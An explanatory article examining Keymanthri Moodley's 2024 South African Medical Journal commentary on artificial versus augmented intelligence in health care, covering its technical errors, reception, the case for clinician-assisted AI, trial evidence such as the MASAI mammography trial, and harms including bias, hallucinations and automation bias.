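# Keymanthri Moodley on artificial intelligence versus augmented intelligence in health care

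## What is Moodley's commentary, and how was it received?

*Artificial intelligence (AI) or augmented intelligence?* is a five-page commentary by the South African bioethicist Keymanthri Moodley, published in the *South African Medical Journal* in January 2024. It discusses how artificial intelligence (AI), the use of computers for work that normally takes human intelligence, affects health care. The title refers to a health service's choice between treating AI as an intelligence in its own right and treating it as an aid to a clinician who still makes the decision, which is roughly what "augmented intelligence" means. Moodley prefers the second approach but says so only in the closing paragraph. Most of the commentary surveys the technology, its likely harms and the rules that might contain them.

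Much of the commentary reflects when it was written, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request, in late 2022. Moodley reports that early adopters were soon using it for sick certificates, patient letters and letters asking medical insurers to pay for costly drugs. South Africa had no law specific to AI. The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA), the statutory body that regulates the country's health professionals, offered limited guidance on telehealth and none on AI.

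### The author and the REDSSA project

Moodley works on medical ethics and law at Stellenbosch University and came to AI after working on an older dispute over who controls what researchers take from African patients. In 2014, Moodley and three colleagues published a study of how South African research participants saw the use, storage and export of their blood samples. In 2021, Moodley and Kleinsmidt asked whether South African data protection law could prevent a repeat of the alleged misuse of African DNA in the United Kingdom. Both papers are among the commentary's fifty references and support one of its arguments, that when rich countries take health data from poorer ones, people may see a repeat of what happened with biological samples.

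The more immediate background is a project called REDSSA, short for Research for Ethical Data Science in Southern Africa (the commentary's acknowledgements have "sub-Saharan Africa" instead). Moodley and Rennie (2023), in *The many faces of the big data revolution in health*, describe it as part of DS-I Africa, a large programme that the US National Institutes of Health sponsor to promote data science for health on the continent. The programme started in 2021 and pairs scientific projects with projects on the ethics, law and social effects of the science. REDSSA is one of the ethics projects, and its partner, INFORM-Africa, uses large data sets from Nigeria and South Africa to study COVID-19 and HIV and to prepare for later pandemics. REDSSA has surveyed 160 researchers from 43 African countries about how they use, share and govern data. A second survey, of research ethics committee members,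 found inadequate regulations and little experience with data-heavy studies.

That 2023 essay contains early versions of much of the later commentary. Moodley and Rennie observe that after decades of complaints about a "data vacuum" in Africa, abundant data now brings its own problems. They give three reasons to think the continent is especially vulnerable. Critical scholarship on data has concentrated on high-income countries; public awareness of data science in Africa appears to be very low, though they concede this needs empirical study; and talk of data as the "new gold" has different connotations where colonial powers plundered actual gold. They also raise concerns about the water and energy that data storage consumes, and borrow Petrozzino's phrase about data as the "oxygen" on which AI depends. The commentary, written for doctors, repeats both the phrase and the environmental concerns.

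### Publication history

The journal accepted the article on 20 November 2023 and published it in volume 114, number 1, pages 16 to 20, in its "In Practice" section. Moodley is the sole author and declares no conflicts of interest. The US National Institute of Mental Health, part of the National Institutes of Health, funded the work. The article carries the usual disclaimer that the content is the author's responsibility and does not necessarily represent the funder's views.

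*Artificial intelligence (AI) or augmented intelligence?* circulates under two slightly different DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to scholarly work. The DOI on the journal's web page contains "v114i1", for issue 1, while the one in the PDF contains "v114i2". The PDF's suggested citation also gives issue 2, although the foot of every page reads "January 2024, Vol. 114, No. 1". The web page has a copyright line of 2023, but the issue's cover date is January 2024. These discrepancies matter little to readers, but a citation index that recognises only one DOI could miss works that list the other.

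### The course of the article

Moodley opens with the history of the stethoscope, from Laennec's wooden instrument of 1816 to a refined version in 1852 and one with built-in AI in 2019, and sets it beside an older picture of medicine as trust, conversation and touch. The article then gives examples of current uses of AI, including hospital robots that deliver meals, a Stanford system that classifies skin lesions and a Swedish trial in breast screening. It also introduces generative AI, which produces new text or images, and the large data sets on which it depends. The middle of the article describes seven kinds of harm: inaccurate information, bias, loss of clinical skill, breaches of privacy, the attribution of human traits to machines, injustice between rich and poor countries, and environmental cost. On governance, Moodley reviews the six principles of the World Health Organization's 2021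 guidance and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, then finds South African law and professional guidance unprepared. The article briefly discusses virtual clinics, where patient and therapist meet as avatars, and "digital twins", computational models that combine many kinds of a patient's data. Moodley concludes by recommending a "hybrid approach" in which people provide care and AI augments it, along with training for students and restraint in the use of energy and water.

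The article covers a lot for five pages, and most topics get a paragraph or less. It contains no new data and works best as an overview for doctors who are new to the issues.

### The technical terms

Most of the AI in the commentary is machine learning, in which a programmer supplies examples and a procedure adjusts the system until its answers fit them. In older software, the programmer writes the rule itself, such as "flag any mole wider than six millimetres". The Stanford skin system learned from 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases. The system being adjusted is often a neural network, a large web of simple calculations that feed into one another. "Deep learning" means training neural networks with many layers.

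Big data provides examples for AI systems to learn from. Moodley first defines it by three properties: volume, the amount of data; velocity, the speed at which people and devices produce the data and computers process them; and variety, the mix of data types. A hospital group that gathers scans, typed notes, laboratory results and minute-by-minute readings from patients' watches has data with all three properties. Moodley then adds veracity, which means that the data are accurate and reliable; value, which means that they are useful to clinicians and patients; and variability, which concerns how consistent they stay over time. For example, a hospital that changes its diagnostic codes halfway through a decade makes its data less consistent.

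The commentary only briefly addresses the differences between these six words. Volume, velocity and variety describe what makes a data set big. Veracity and value are standards that a big data set may fail to meet. Moodley's worries about bias begin with these standards, since even millions of records will mislead if they leave out the people whom the system later treats. South Africa also has a more basic difficulty. The 2025 scoping review *Use of artificial intelligence in healthcare in South Africa* describes slow uptake of machine learning in the health sector, many studies on HIV and tuberculosis, and limited access to the big data that the country routinely collects.

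A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system trained on enormous quantities of text. Given some words, it calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until it has an answer. A large multimodal model (LMM) also handles images, audio or video. Moodley has a good clinical reason to care about the difference, because a consultation includes far more than language: the physical examination, blood results, X-rays, genetic information, and the patient's expression, distress and living conditions. A text-only system can use these only after someone has put them into words.

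Some of the technical detail in this part of the commentary is wrong or loose. Moodley calls parameters the variables "used to train" a language model, but they are the numbers that training sets. In a formula that estimates blood pressure as *a* × age + *b*, age is the variable that the user supplies, while *a* and *b* are the parameters. A language model has billions of parameters, and together they are what it has learned. Moodley's threshold of one billion parameters is only a rule of thumb. The "GPT" in ChatGPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", not, as the article says, "Generative Pertaining Transformer". "Pre-trained" refers to the long first stage of learning from text.

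Moodley makes a larger mistake about multimodal models, giving GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 as examples of LMMs with over a trillion parameters that take in text, images, audio and video. Google built Med-PaLM 2 to answer medical questions in text, and its multimodal relative, Med-PaLM M, was a separate system. Med-PaLM 2 also can't have had over a trillion parameters, because it was based on PaLM 2, and Google described the largest PaLM 2 model as significantly smaller than the original PaLM, which had 540 billion. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, which at launch accepted text and images but not audio or video. So in late 2023 the all-round clinical system Moodley had in mind was further off than Moodley suggests.

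Moodley's argument about harms uses two other statements that need adjusting. Moodley places hallucinations, the false or invented content that a model presents as fact, in "reinforcement learning", a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for preferred answers. Models that never went through that stage also hallucinate. Hallucinations occur as the model writes, when a likely-sounding continuation has no basis in fact. Moodley also describes successful AI as needing data "constantly fed back" into its networks, but in many systems the developer fixes the parameters before release. A patient's details typed into such a chatbot do not change the model unless the company keeps them and uses them in later training. The danger to privacy is real either way, but it depends heavily on what the company stores and what its contract allows.

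These small errors do little to weaken the ethical argument, which does not depend on the parameter counts, but they make the technical paragraphs unreliable as a reference.

### Reception

*South African General Practitioner* reprinted Moodley's commentary on 10 December 2024 (volume 5, number 4, pages 170 to 175) under the heading "Ethics in Practice". The reprint keeps the original wording, including its technical slips, and one passage was out of date by then. It describes the European Union's AI Act as awaiting approval, although the EU had adopted the law that June.

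The commentary's scholarly reception is harder to determine. Searches by title, author and DOI turn up no published reply and no work that cites it, but such searches miss much that a citation index would catch, and the commentary's two DOIs make citations harder to find. The reference lists of later South African writing on the same questions give a rough check. Four pieces from 2026 are close enough in subject that one might expect them to cite the commentary. One of these pieces reviews Booklet 20, the HPCSA's first ethical guidelines on AI, which the council published in late 2025.

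| Piece | Kind and place | References | Lists Moodley's commentary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janneker, Nodikida and colleagues (2026) | Review of Booklet 20 for the South African Medical Association's AI task team, *South African Medical Journal* | 16 | No |
| von Pressentin, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting care, not replacing it* | Editorial, *South African Family Practice* | 11 | No |
| Szabo, Kotze and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians and artificial intelligence* | Letter, *South African Medical Journal* | 9 | No |
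| Szabo, Kotzé and colleagues (2026), in *Psychiatry and artificial intelligence* | Editorial, *South African Journal of Psychiatry* | 19 | No |

The same eight people wrote the letter and the psychiatry editorial, so the table records the habits of only three groups of authors, in one country, about two years after publication.

The absence is still a little surprising, because two of the four pieces appeared in the journal that had published the commentary, and the title of the family-practice editorial would also suit Moodley's conclusion. Von Pressentin and colleagues want AI to support primary care without displacing the relationship between patient and clinician, insist on human review of its output, and warn that it may worsen inequality. For earlier discussion they cite two editorials from their own journal, published in 2022 and 2024. Szabo and colleagues share Moodley's concern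 with consent, biased data and trust between doctor and patient. On the ethics and law of medical AI, their letter and their editorial both cite a 2025 article by Ngcobo in an issue of the *South African Medical Journal* devoted to AI. The task team's review cites an article on data privacy from the same issue.

A likely reason is that South African doctors had no guidance on AI in January 2024 but had some by 2026. Three of the four pieces cite Booklet 20 itself, which is the natural source for telling colleagues what the rules now are. An article that pointed out the lack of guidance is much less useful as a reference once some guidance exists.

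The shared concerns are not evidence of uncited influence, because people who start from the same guidance can reach similar views without reading one another. Moodley was mostly gathering arguments already in circulation, and the task team and the family doctors also cite the 2021 World Health Organization guidance that supplies the commentary's ethical framework. The reprint is the remaining traceable sign of the commentary's reception. Reference lists would not show whether the commentary changed doctors' practice, since most of the general practitioners who received the reprint do not write journal articles.

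## Should AI assist clinicians rather than replace them?

Moodley answers the question in the commentary's title in one sentence: "A hybrid approach where AI augments human healthcare provision seems prudent." The phrase "augmented intelligence" appears only in the title and two sentences after this answer, where Moodley says its benefits must be celebrated. Moodley never defines the phrase, and the medical associations that popularised it have not used it consistently.

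### The term

The idea of augmented intelligence began in computing. *Integrating augmented intelligence and artificial intelligence into primary healthcare* (Sailin @ Stalin, 2025) traces it to Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described ways to increase a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. In June 2018, the American Medical Association (AMA) passed its first policy on AI and chose "augmented intelligence" as the name for the whole subject. Jesse Ehrenfeld, an AMA board member, said then that AI combined with a clinician could deliver care in a way that "outperforms what either can do alone".

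In October 2019 the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement in which "AI" stood for augmented intelligence (WMA, 2019). This left it without a term for systems that work without a doctor. The WMA withdrew the statement in October 2025, and its replacement defines artificial intelligence separately and describes augmented intelligence as AI designed to support human capabilities in health care (WMA, 2025). The new statement also adds a "physician-in-the-loop" rule, which requires a licensed physician to review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. Yet in the preamble the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, as long as people remain accountable. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because software isn't performing a task independently if a physician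 must check it every time.

The AMA has a similar difficulty. Its current web page, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, describes augmented intelligence as a view of AI that stresses its assistive role. The AMA's detailed policy, which Tyroch (2026) reprints in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asks for a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions". One possible exception is already in use in Utah, where a pilot project allows the company Doctronic to let software renew prescriptions by itself. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA's delegates voted in June 2026 to press for laws that would put such tools under the treating physician's direction. The delegates also asked the association to study how regulators might license autonomous AI.

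These statements use "augmented intelligence" to refer to a tool's purpose, to who makes the final decision, or to a prediction that people and software do better together. None of these meanings specifies how much of the work a person must do. Stefanacci (2026), in *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, gives an extreme example, a letter to a geriatrics journal that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely from a single prompt. Stefanacci changed one word and calls the result augmented intelligence because an expert directed the software, checked the text and took responsibility for it. Moodley's sentence is compatible with that usage, and also with a much stricter one in which the clinician examines the patient and reaches a view before consulting any software.

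### The argument

Moodley does not set out a formal argument for the hybrid approach, but the article contains the materials for one:

1. AI performs well on some defined clinical tasks, such as classifying skin lesions and screening mammograms.
2. Clinical care also requires a history, a physical examination, attention to non-verbal cues and emotion, and knowledge of the patient's social circumstances.
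3. Errors in medicine are unusually costly.
4. Human dignity is the central value in health care, and AI may diminish the role of human intelligence, experience and empathy.
5. AI should therefore augment the care that people provide.

Moodley cites clinical studies only for the claim about AI's performance. The claim about examination and empathy is plausible, but Moodley makes it while arguing for multimodal models over text-only ones, so in context it is an argument for better AI. It would become a weaker argument for human clinicians as software got better at interpreting images, sound and video, unless the examination and the relationship matter for more than the information they provide. Moodley hints that they do in the opening paragraph, on trust and the ritual of touch, but doesn't argue for it.

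The harm caused by errors could support either side. If software makes fewer errors than a doctor on some task, that harm is a reason to use the software. Moodley asserts that dignity is central but does not explain how a clinician's involvement protects it. A patient who waits a year for a specialist may not feel that the delay respects their dignity.

The conclusion also depends on two premises that Moodley leaves unstated: that a clinician using AI decides at least as well as the AI would alone, and that a clinician is available. Without them, the argument still supports caution, which may be all Moodley meant by "seems prudent". A hospital can switch off an AI assistant that performs badly much more easily than it can rebuild a department it has closed.

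### The Stanford and Swedish studies

Moodley's first example of AI's diagnostic ability is the Stanford skin study, which Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) published as *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*. Moodley describes the system as equivalent to the diagnostic competence of 21 board-certified dermatologists, but the study compared them on only two tasks. The dermatologists and the software looked at photographs of lesions that a biopsy had already identified, and had to distinguish either a common skin cancer from a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis, or a melanoma from an ordinary mole. The software matched the dermatologists on both.

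The study used nearly all of its 129,450 images to train and tune the system, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) reports that the comparison with dermatologists used 376 images. The review also describes a harder test, sorting lesions into nine categories, in which the system was right about 55% of the time and the dermatologists about 54%. Their results were similar partly because both were often wrong. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that other researchers could not repeat the work because the Stanford group did not release its data.

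No patient received care from the system in this study. A dermatologist in a clinic can feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and look at the rest of the skin. The study therefore supports the claim that AI can do a defined task well, but provides no evidence on whether AI should assist or replace dermatologists.

The Swedish trial is much better evidence, and it supports Moodley's conclusion more directly than Moodley's summary of it would suggest. Moodley writes that AI screening systems found 20% more cancers than "human radiographers" and cut screening time by 44%. This sounds like a contest between software and people. In fact the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. (Radiographers take the images; radiologists read them.)

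Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), the interim report that Moodley cites. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or higher, but radiologists saw the marks only after a first look at the images. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for more tests.

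The interim report covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, which is where the 20% comes from. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052), and the analysis was meant to check that detection had not dropped to an unsafe level. The 44% is the reduction in the number of readings (46,345 with AI and 83,231 without), and Lång and colleagues did not measure how long the readings took.

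The final results appeared in January 2026, two years after the commentary. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed clear. These matter because detecting more cancers at screening does little good if it still misses just as many dangerous ones. The table combines these results with the detection rates collected in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

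| Measure | Radiologists with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, full trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

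In the full trial of nearly 106,000 women, the rise in detection was statistically significant, but the fall in interval cancers was not. The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. They estimated that it led to 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported reading met their criterion.

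Some of the additional cancers may never have harmed the woman. In the interim analysis, radiologists with AI found 60 cancers that had not spread beyond where they began, compared with 38 without AI, and Lång and colleagues were concerned that this might mean overdiagnosis. An expert panel takes a more favourable view in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), because most of the additional cancers in the full trial were small but invasive. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

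MASAI is therefore good evidence that AI can help radiologists, at least in one Swedish screening programme with mostly experienced readers. It is weaker evidence against replacing them. The trial had no group in which software alone read the mammograms, so the results cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. AI also replaced the second reader for 92% of the women in its group. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, the radiologists found six cancers, or about one per 5,000 mammograms. Health services short of radiologists will eventually ask whether anyone needs to read those images.

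### Does a clinician with AI do better than AI alone?

Ehrenfeld predicted in 2018 that clinicians and AI together would outperform either alone, but there was little evidence at the time. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) later pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are usually right can tell when to ignore poor advice, but people who are less accurate than the software often overrule it when it is correct.

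A trial that Sánchez reviews found this pattern in medicine. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, all with the usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which makes the problem worse for defenders of augmentation because a doctor who overrules the software is more likely to be making a mistake.

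One reply is that the format of such trials favours the software. In a written case, someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings to include. This is much of the work that Moodley says clinical care requires, and GPT-4 did none of it. The 92% measures how well a model reasons from a good summary, which someone would first have to prepare for a real patient.

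Other trials have had better results for assistance. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases about what to do next for a patient, rather than about diagnosis, as in the earlier trial. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor to the software made no measurable difference.

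Sánchez also describes clear gains in colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on screen during the procedure. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it. Sánchez suggests that assistance works well here because the doctor can check a highlighted spot at a glance. To check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation, but it fits the mammography results and the weak result for GPT-4.

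The most relevant African evidence comes from Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult, which checked the electronic record during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. The clinicians could ignore the warnings. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These busy clinics are closer to South African primary care than a Swedish screening unit is. However, OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research, and patients in the two groups did not report significantly different recoveries. The study also did not test AI alone, which could hardly have handled those visits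 without someone to see the patient and enter the findings.

AI often improves clinicians' work, which is enough to justify giving it to them. Whether a clinician improves on what AI does depends on the task. For some narrow tasks, health services already use AI without a specialist. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software read photographs of the retina with no specialist checking them. It detected 87.2% of those with eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without, which met the targets the US Food and Drug Administration had set.

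Keeping a clinician in charge may still be right where the software is more accurate, for instance because patients want someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But giving the clinician the final decision is less of a safeguard than it seems. De Melo-Martín (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, points out that a doctor who agrees with an AI recommendation needs no special reason, while one who disagrees may have to justify the decision and will look reckless if the patient does badly. Doctors under that pressure may defer to the software even though the rules leave the decision to them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, makes this more likely.

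### Where there is no clinician to assist

AI can augment a clinician only where there is one, and in much of southern Africa there may be no radiologist to read a chest X-ray. Screening for tuberculosis (TB) is an example. A mobile clinic takes an X-ray, and software scores how likely the image is to show TB. If the score is above the programme's chosen threshold, staff collect sputum for a laboratory test; if it is below, the person usually goes home. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that programmes could use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over.

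South Africa uses this kind of screening on a large scale. In Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), Naidoo mentions a study that screened nearly 10,000 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal and a national programme with AI-assisted X-rays that had reached more than 450,000 people through 33 mobile clinics by late 2024.

This is hard to call augmented intelligence as the medical associations understand it. The AMA's policy defines the qualified human in the loop as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. A mobile clinic with such a physician would need the software much less. The WMA's rule that a physician must review every output would also stop the programme, unless TB screening counts as one of the well-defined tasks that AI may perform independently.

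Moodley's wording allows a broader reading. In the hybrid approach, AI augments "human healthcare provision", which could mean the health service as a whole. In that sense, software that reads X-rays in a van augments a service in which people still take the image, run the laboratory test and treat the patient. This is a reasonable defence of the commentary, but it gives up much of the contrast in the title, because the software has still replaced a human reader. That replacement improves the service, since the realistic alternative was often that nobody would read the X-ray.

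The software's accuracy matters more when it replaces the human reader. Von Pressentin and colleagues note that positive results still need a confirmatory test, and that in African studies the software performed less consistently in older adults, people with HIV and people who had previously had TB. This is to be expected, because old TB leaves scars that can look like new disease, and advanced HIV can make active TB harder to see on an X-ray.

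The confirmatory test can correct false alarms but not missed cases, because only people the software flags are tested. Suppose that a programme screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have TB, and that the software flags 90% of those with the disease and 30% of those without it. Staff would test 312 people, and the laboratory would clear the 294 who do not have TB. The other two people with TB would go home with a clear result, and nobody would look at their X-rays again. If the software flagged only 75% of people with both HIV and TB, it would miss five in every 20 of them. (These figures are invented for illustration.) South Africa has a very large number of people with HIV, so a programme there needs to know how well the software works for them. Naidoo recommends testing such tools in the rural and urban clinics that will use them and adjusting the criteria for each population. For TB software,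 those criteria would include the threshold.

Von Pressentin and colleagues, whose general position is close to Moodley's, are more specific about what assistance would involve. For patients, they describe a question-and-answer service within MomConnect, South Africa's mobile phone programme for pregnant women and new mothers. The software matches each question to an answer that staff have already approved, and passes urgent cases to a person. For clinicians, they expect help with notes, messages and referrals to bring the earliest benefit. They also mention AI that helps health workers estimate the age of a pregnancy by ultrasound. In each example, a person either does the clinical work or has approved the words the patient reads.

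TB screening is the exception among von Pressentin and colleagues' examples. They insist on human review of generative AI, but they welcome X-ray software that WHO allows to work without a human reader. This position makes sense if the amount of review can depend on the task and on who is available to do it. They treat the confirmatory test as the safeguard, but they do not say who should recheck the X-rays that the software has passed as clear.

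## Which harms does the commentary warn of, and what has later evidence shown?

Moodley introduces the harms of medical AI with the idea of debt, in which people save time now and face the consequences later. Technical debt builds up when people put a new system into use without adequate safety checks. Ethical debt builds up when they deploy AI "without fully examining and addressing the potential ethical consequences", a phrase Moodley takes from Petrozzino.

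Sánchez describes two American cases that fit these definitions well. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. This was technical debt, because an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

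The other case is a commercial program that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. Its designers used past spending as a measure of illness. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients who needed help. When researchers simulated replacing spending with a direct measure of illness, the Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program worked as designed, so a test of its accuracy would not have found the fault.

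Casey Fiesler, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in the World Economic Forum's *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?* (2023) that developers can reduce ethical debt only by thinking ahead about what might go wrong, which their training does not necessarily teach. In Presbyterian Outlook's reprint of the article, *AI has social consequences, but who pays the price?*, Fiesler also says that the people who incur ethical debt rarely bear its consequences. The debt metaphor is a little misleading here, because borrowers normally repay their own debts, while the patients whom the spending-based program passed over were harmed by a debt they had not incurred.

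Douglas et al. (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, use "ethical debt" for systems whose makers and users failed to anticipate the ethical problems. Moodley's broader definition also covers problems that people foresaw but did nothing about. This definition is more useful in medicine because most of the harms Moodley lists were already well known in January 2024.

### Bias

Moodley describes two ways in which bias gets into medical AI. Developers may have too few examples from some groups, since clinical trials have often left out women, children, disabled people and some ethnic groups. A system trained on few such patients will usually make more mistakes with them. Medical records may also preserve past discrimination. If doctors used to dismiss women's chest pain as anxiety, a model trained on their diagnoses will reproduce the mistake and look accurate when developers test it on the same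 records.

Collecting more data helps when a group is missing from the records, but not when the records reflect prejudice. It also would not have fixed the spending-based program, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Moodley does not discuss this last source of bias, which is particularly hard for clinicians to notice because they see only the final score.

Moodley's most concrete example is the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. An ordinary oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and calculates the oxygen level from how much of each gets through, without using AI. Skin pigment affects the result, and manufacturers calibrated many oximeters mostly on people with light skin, so the devices tend to read too high in people with dark skin.

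Sjoding and colleagues measured the effect in 2020, in US hospital patients whose oximeters gave a fairly reassuring reading of 92% to 96%. Blood tests showed that the true oxygen level was dangerously low, below 88%, in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

The oximeter works as an analogy for AI because its makers did not intend the bias and its users could not see it. Oximeters could also introduce bias into AI. If a hospital trained a model to predict which patients will run short of oxygen, and used oximeter readings as the record of who did, the model would learn to treat those 117 cases as healthy. Testing the model against the same readings would not reveal this error, so the hospital would find it only by comparing the model's predictions with blood tests.

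South Africa has little data to train its own models or check imported ones. *Use of artificial intelligence in healthcare in South Africa* found only 35 studies of machine learning in the country's health care from 2020 to 2024, and a lack of big data in every field except cancer. Some data sets were tiny. One study used data from 17 mothers to predict signs of diabetes in pregnancy, and another analysed how ten girls walked. A few were much larger, including one with 11,374 photographs of rapid HIV tests.

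South African hospitals will therefore often use systems trained on data from patients in other countries. Szabo and colleagues raise this concern about psychiatry, where language matters as much as biology, and call for better representation of African languages. Testing an imported system takes far less data than training a new one, so a shortage of big data does not justify skipping the test.

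### False information

Moodley warns that hallucinations could contaminate the evidence medicine relies on and contribute to the kind of misinformation that spread during COVID-19. Hallucinations occur when a trained model generates text, not during reinforcement learning as Moodley says, though any stage of training can make them more or less likely.

*Do No Harm?* (2026) divides clinical hallucinations into errors of fact, such as a wrong drug dose, and departures from what the user supplied. A discharge letter that mentions a penicillin allergy the patient does not have is unfaithful to the record, even though everything it says about penicillin may be true. Moodley describes hallucinations as information with no basis in the training data, which does not really cover the letter. Yet doctors were already using ChatGPT for letters and notes when Moodley wrote.

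The largest check of AI-written clinical notes, by Asgari and colleagues, covered 12,999 sentences from 18 set-ups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At those rates, 50-sentence notes would contain about one serious hallucination for every three notes. The clinicians also found a higher omission rate, 3.45%. Omissions may be harder to catch than hallucinations because a doctor checking the note has to remember what is missing.

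Newer models do better on some tasks. In August 2026, *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* reported clinicians' ratings of 24 answers from each of five chatbots.

| Chatbot | Answers with a hallucination | Answers with a safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
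| Grok 4.3 | 1 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 5 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The clinicians rated every safety risk as low, but 24 answers are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The ranking may also change with the subject. In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, an October 2026 test on bone death in the hip, ChatGPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate of hallucinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

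A single hallucination rate also doesn't show how serious the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that the usual count treats an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol as equal. Staff at a Japanese hospital that used AI to draft discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients found 19 hallucinations. Ten of these could have affected diagnosis or treatment, including five of the six outright fabrications (*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*).

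Moodley was right to take hallucinations seriously, but nobody can yet give a single rate for how often they occur across medicine. A November 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, found only five studies that had tested models directly, and they were too different to combine.

### Automation bias

An AI error does the most harm when the clinician does not notice it. Moodley warns of automation bias, citing a 2011 review and a textbook chapter that Moodley co-wrote. Better evidence is now available, although most of it comes from artificial tests.

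*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors.

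The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but part of it may simply reflect the loss of useful help, because doctors in the group with planted errors had sound advice on three cases instead of six. Since no group worked without AI, the trial cannot show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained doctors, as Sánchez notes, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

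Two other studies did compare wrong advice with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped participants a great deal, but wrong advice pushed their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. Sánchez reports a smaller study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a warning was apparently enough to make the readers less likely to find the cancer, even without a false statement from the software.

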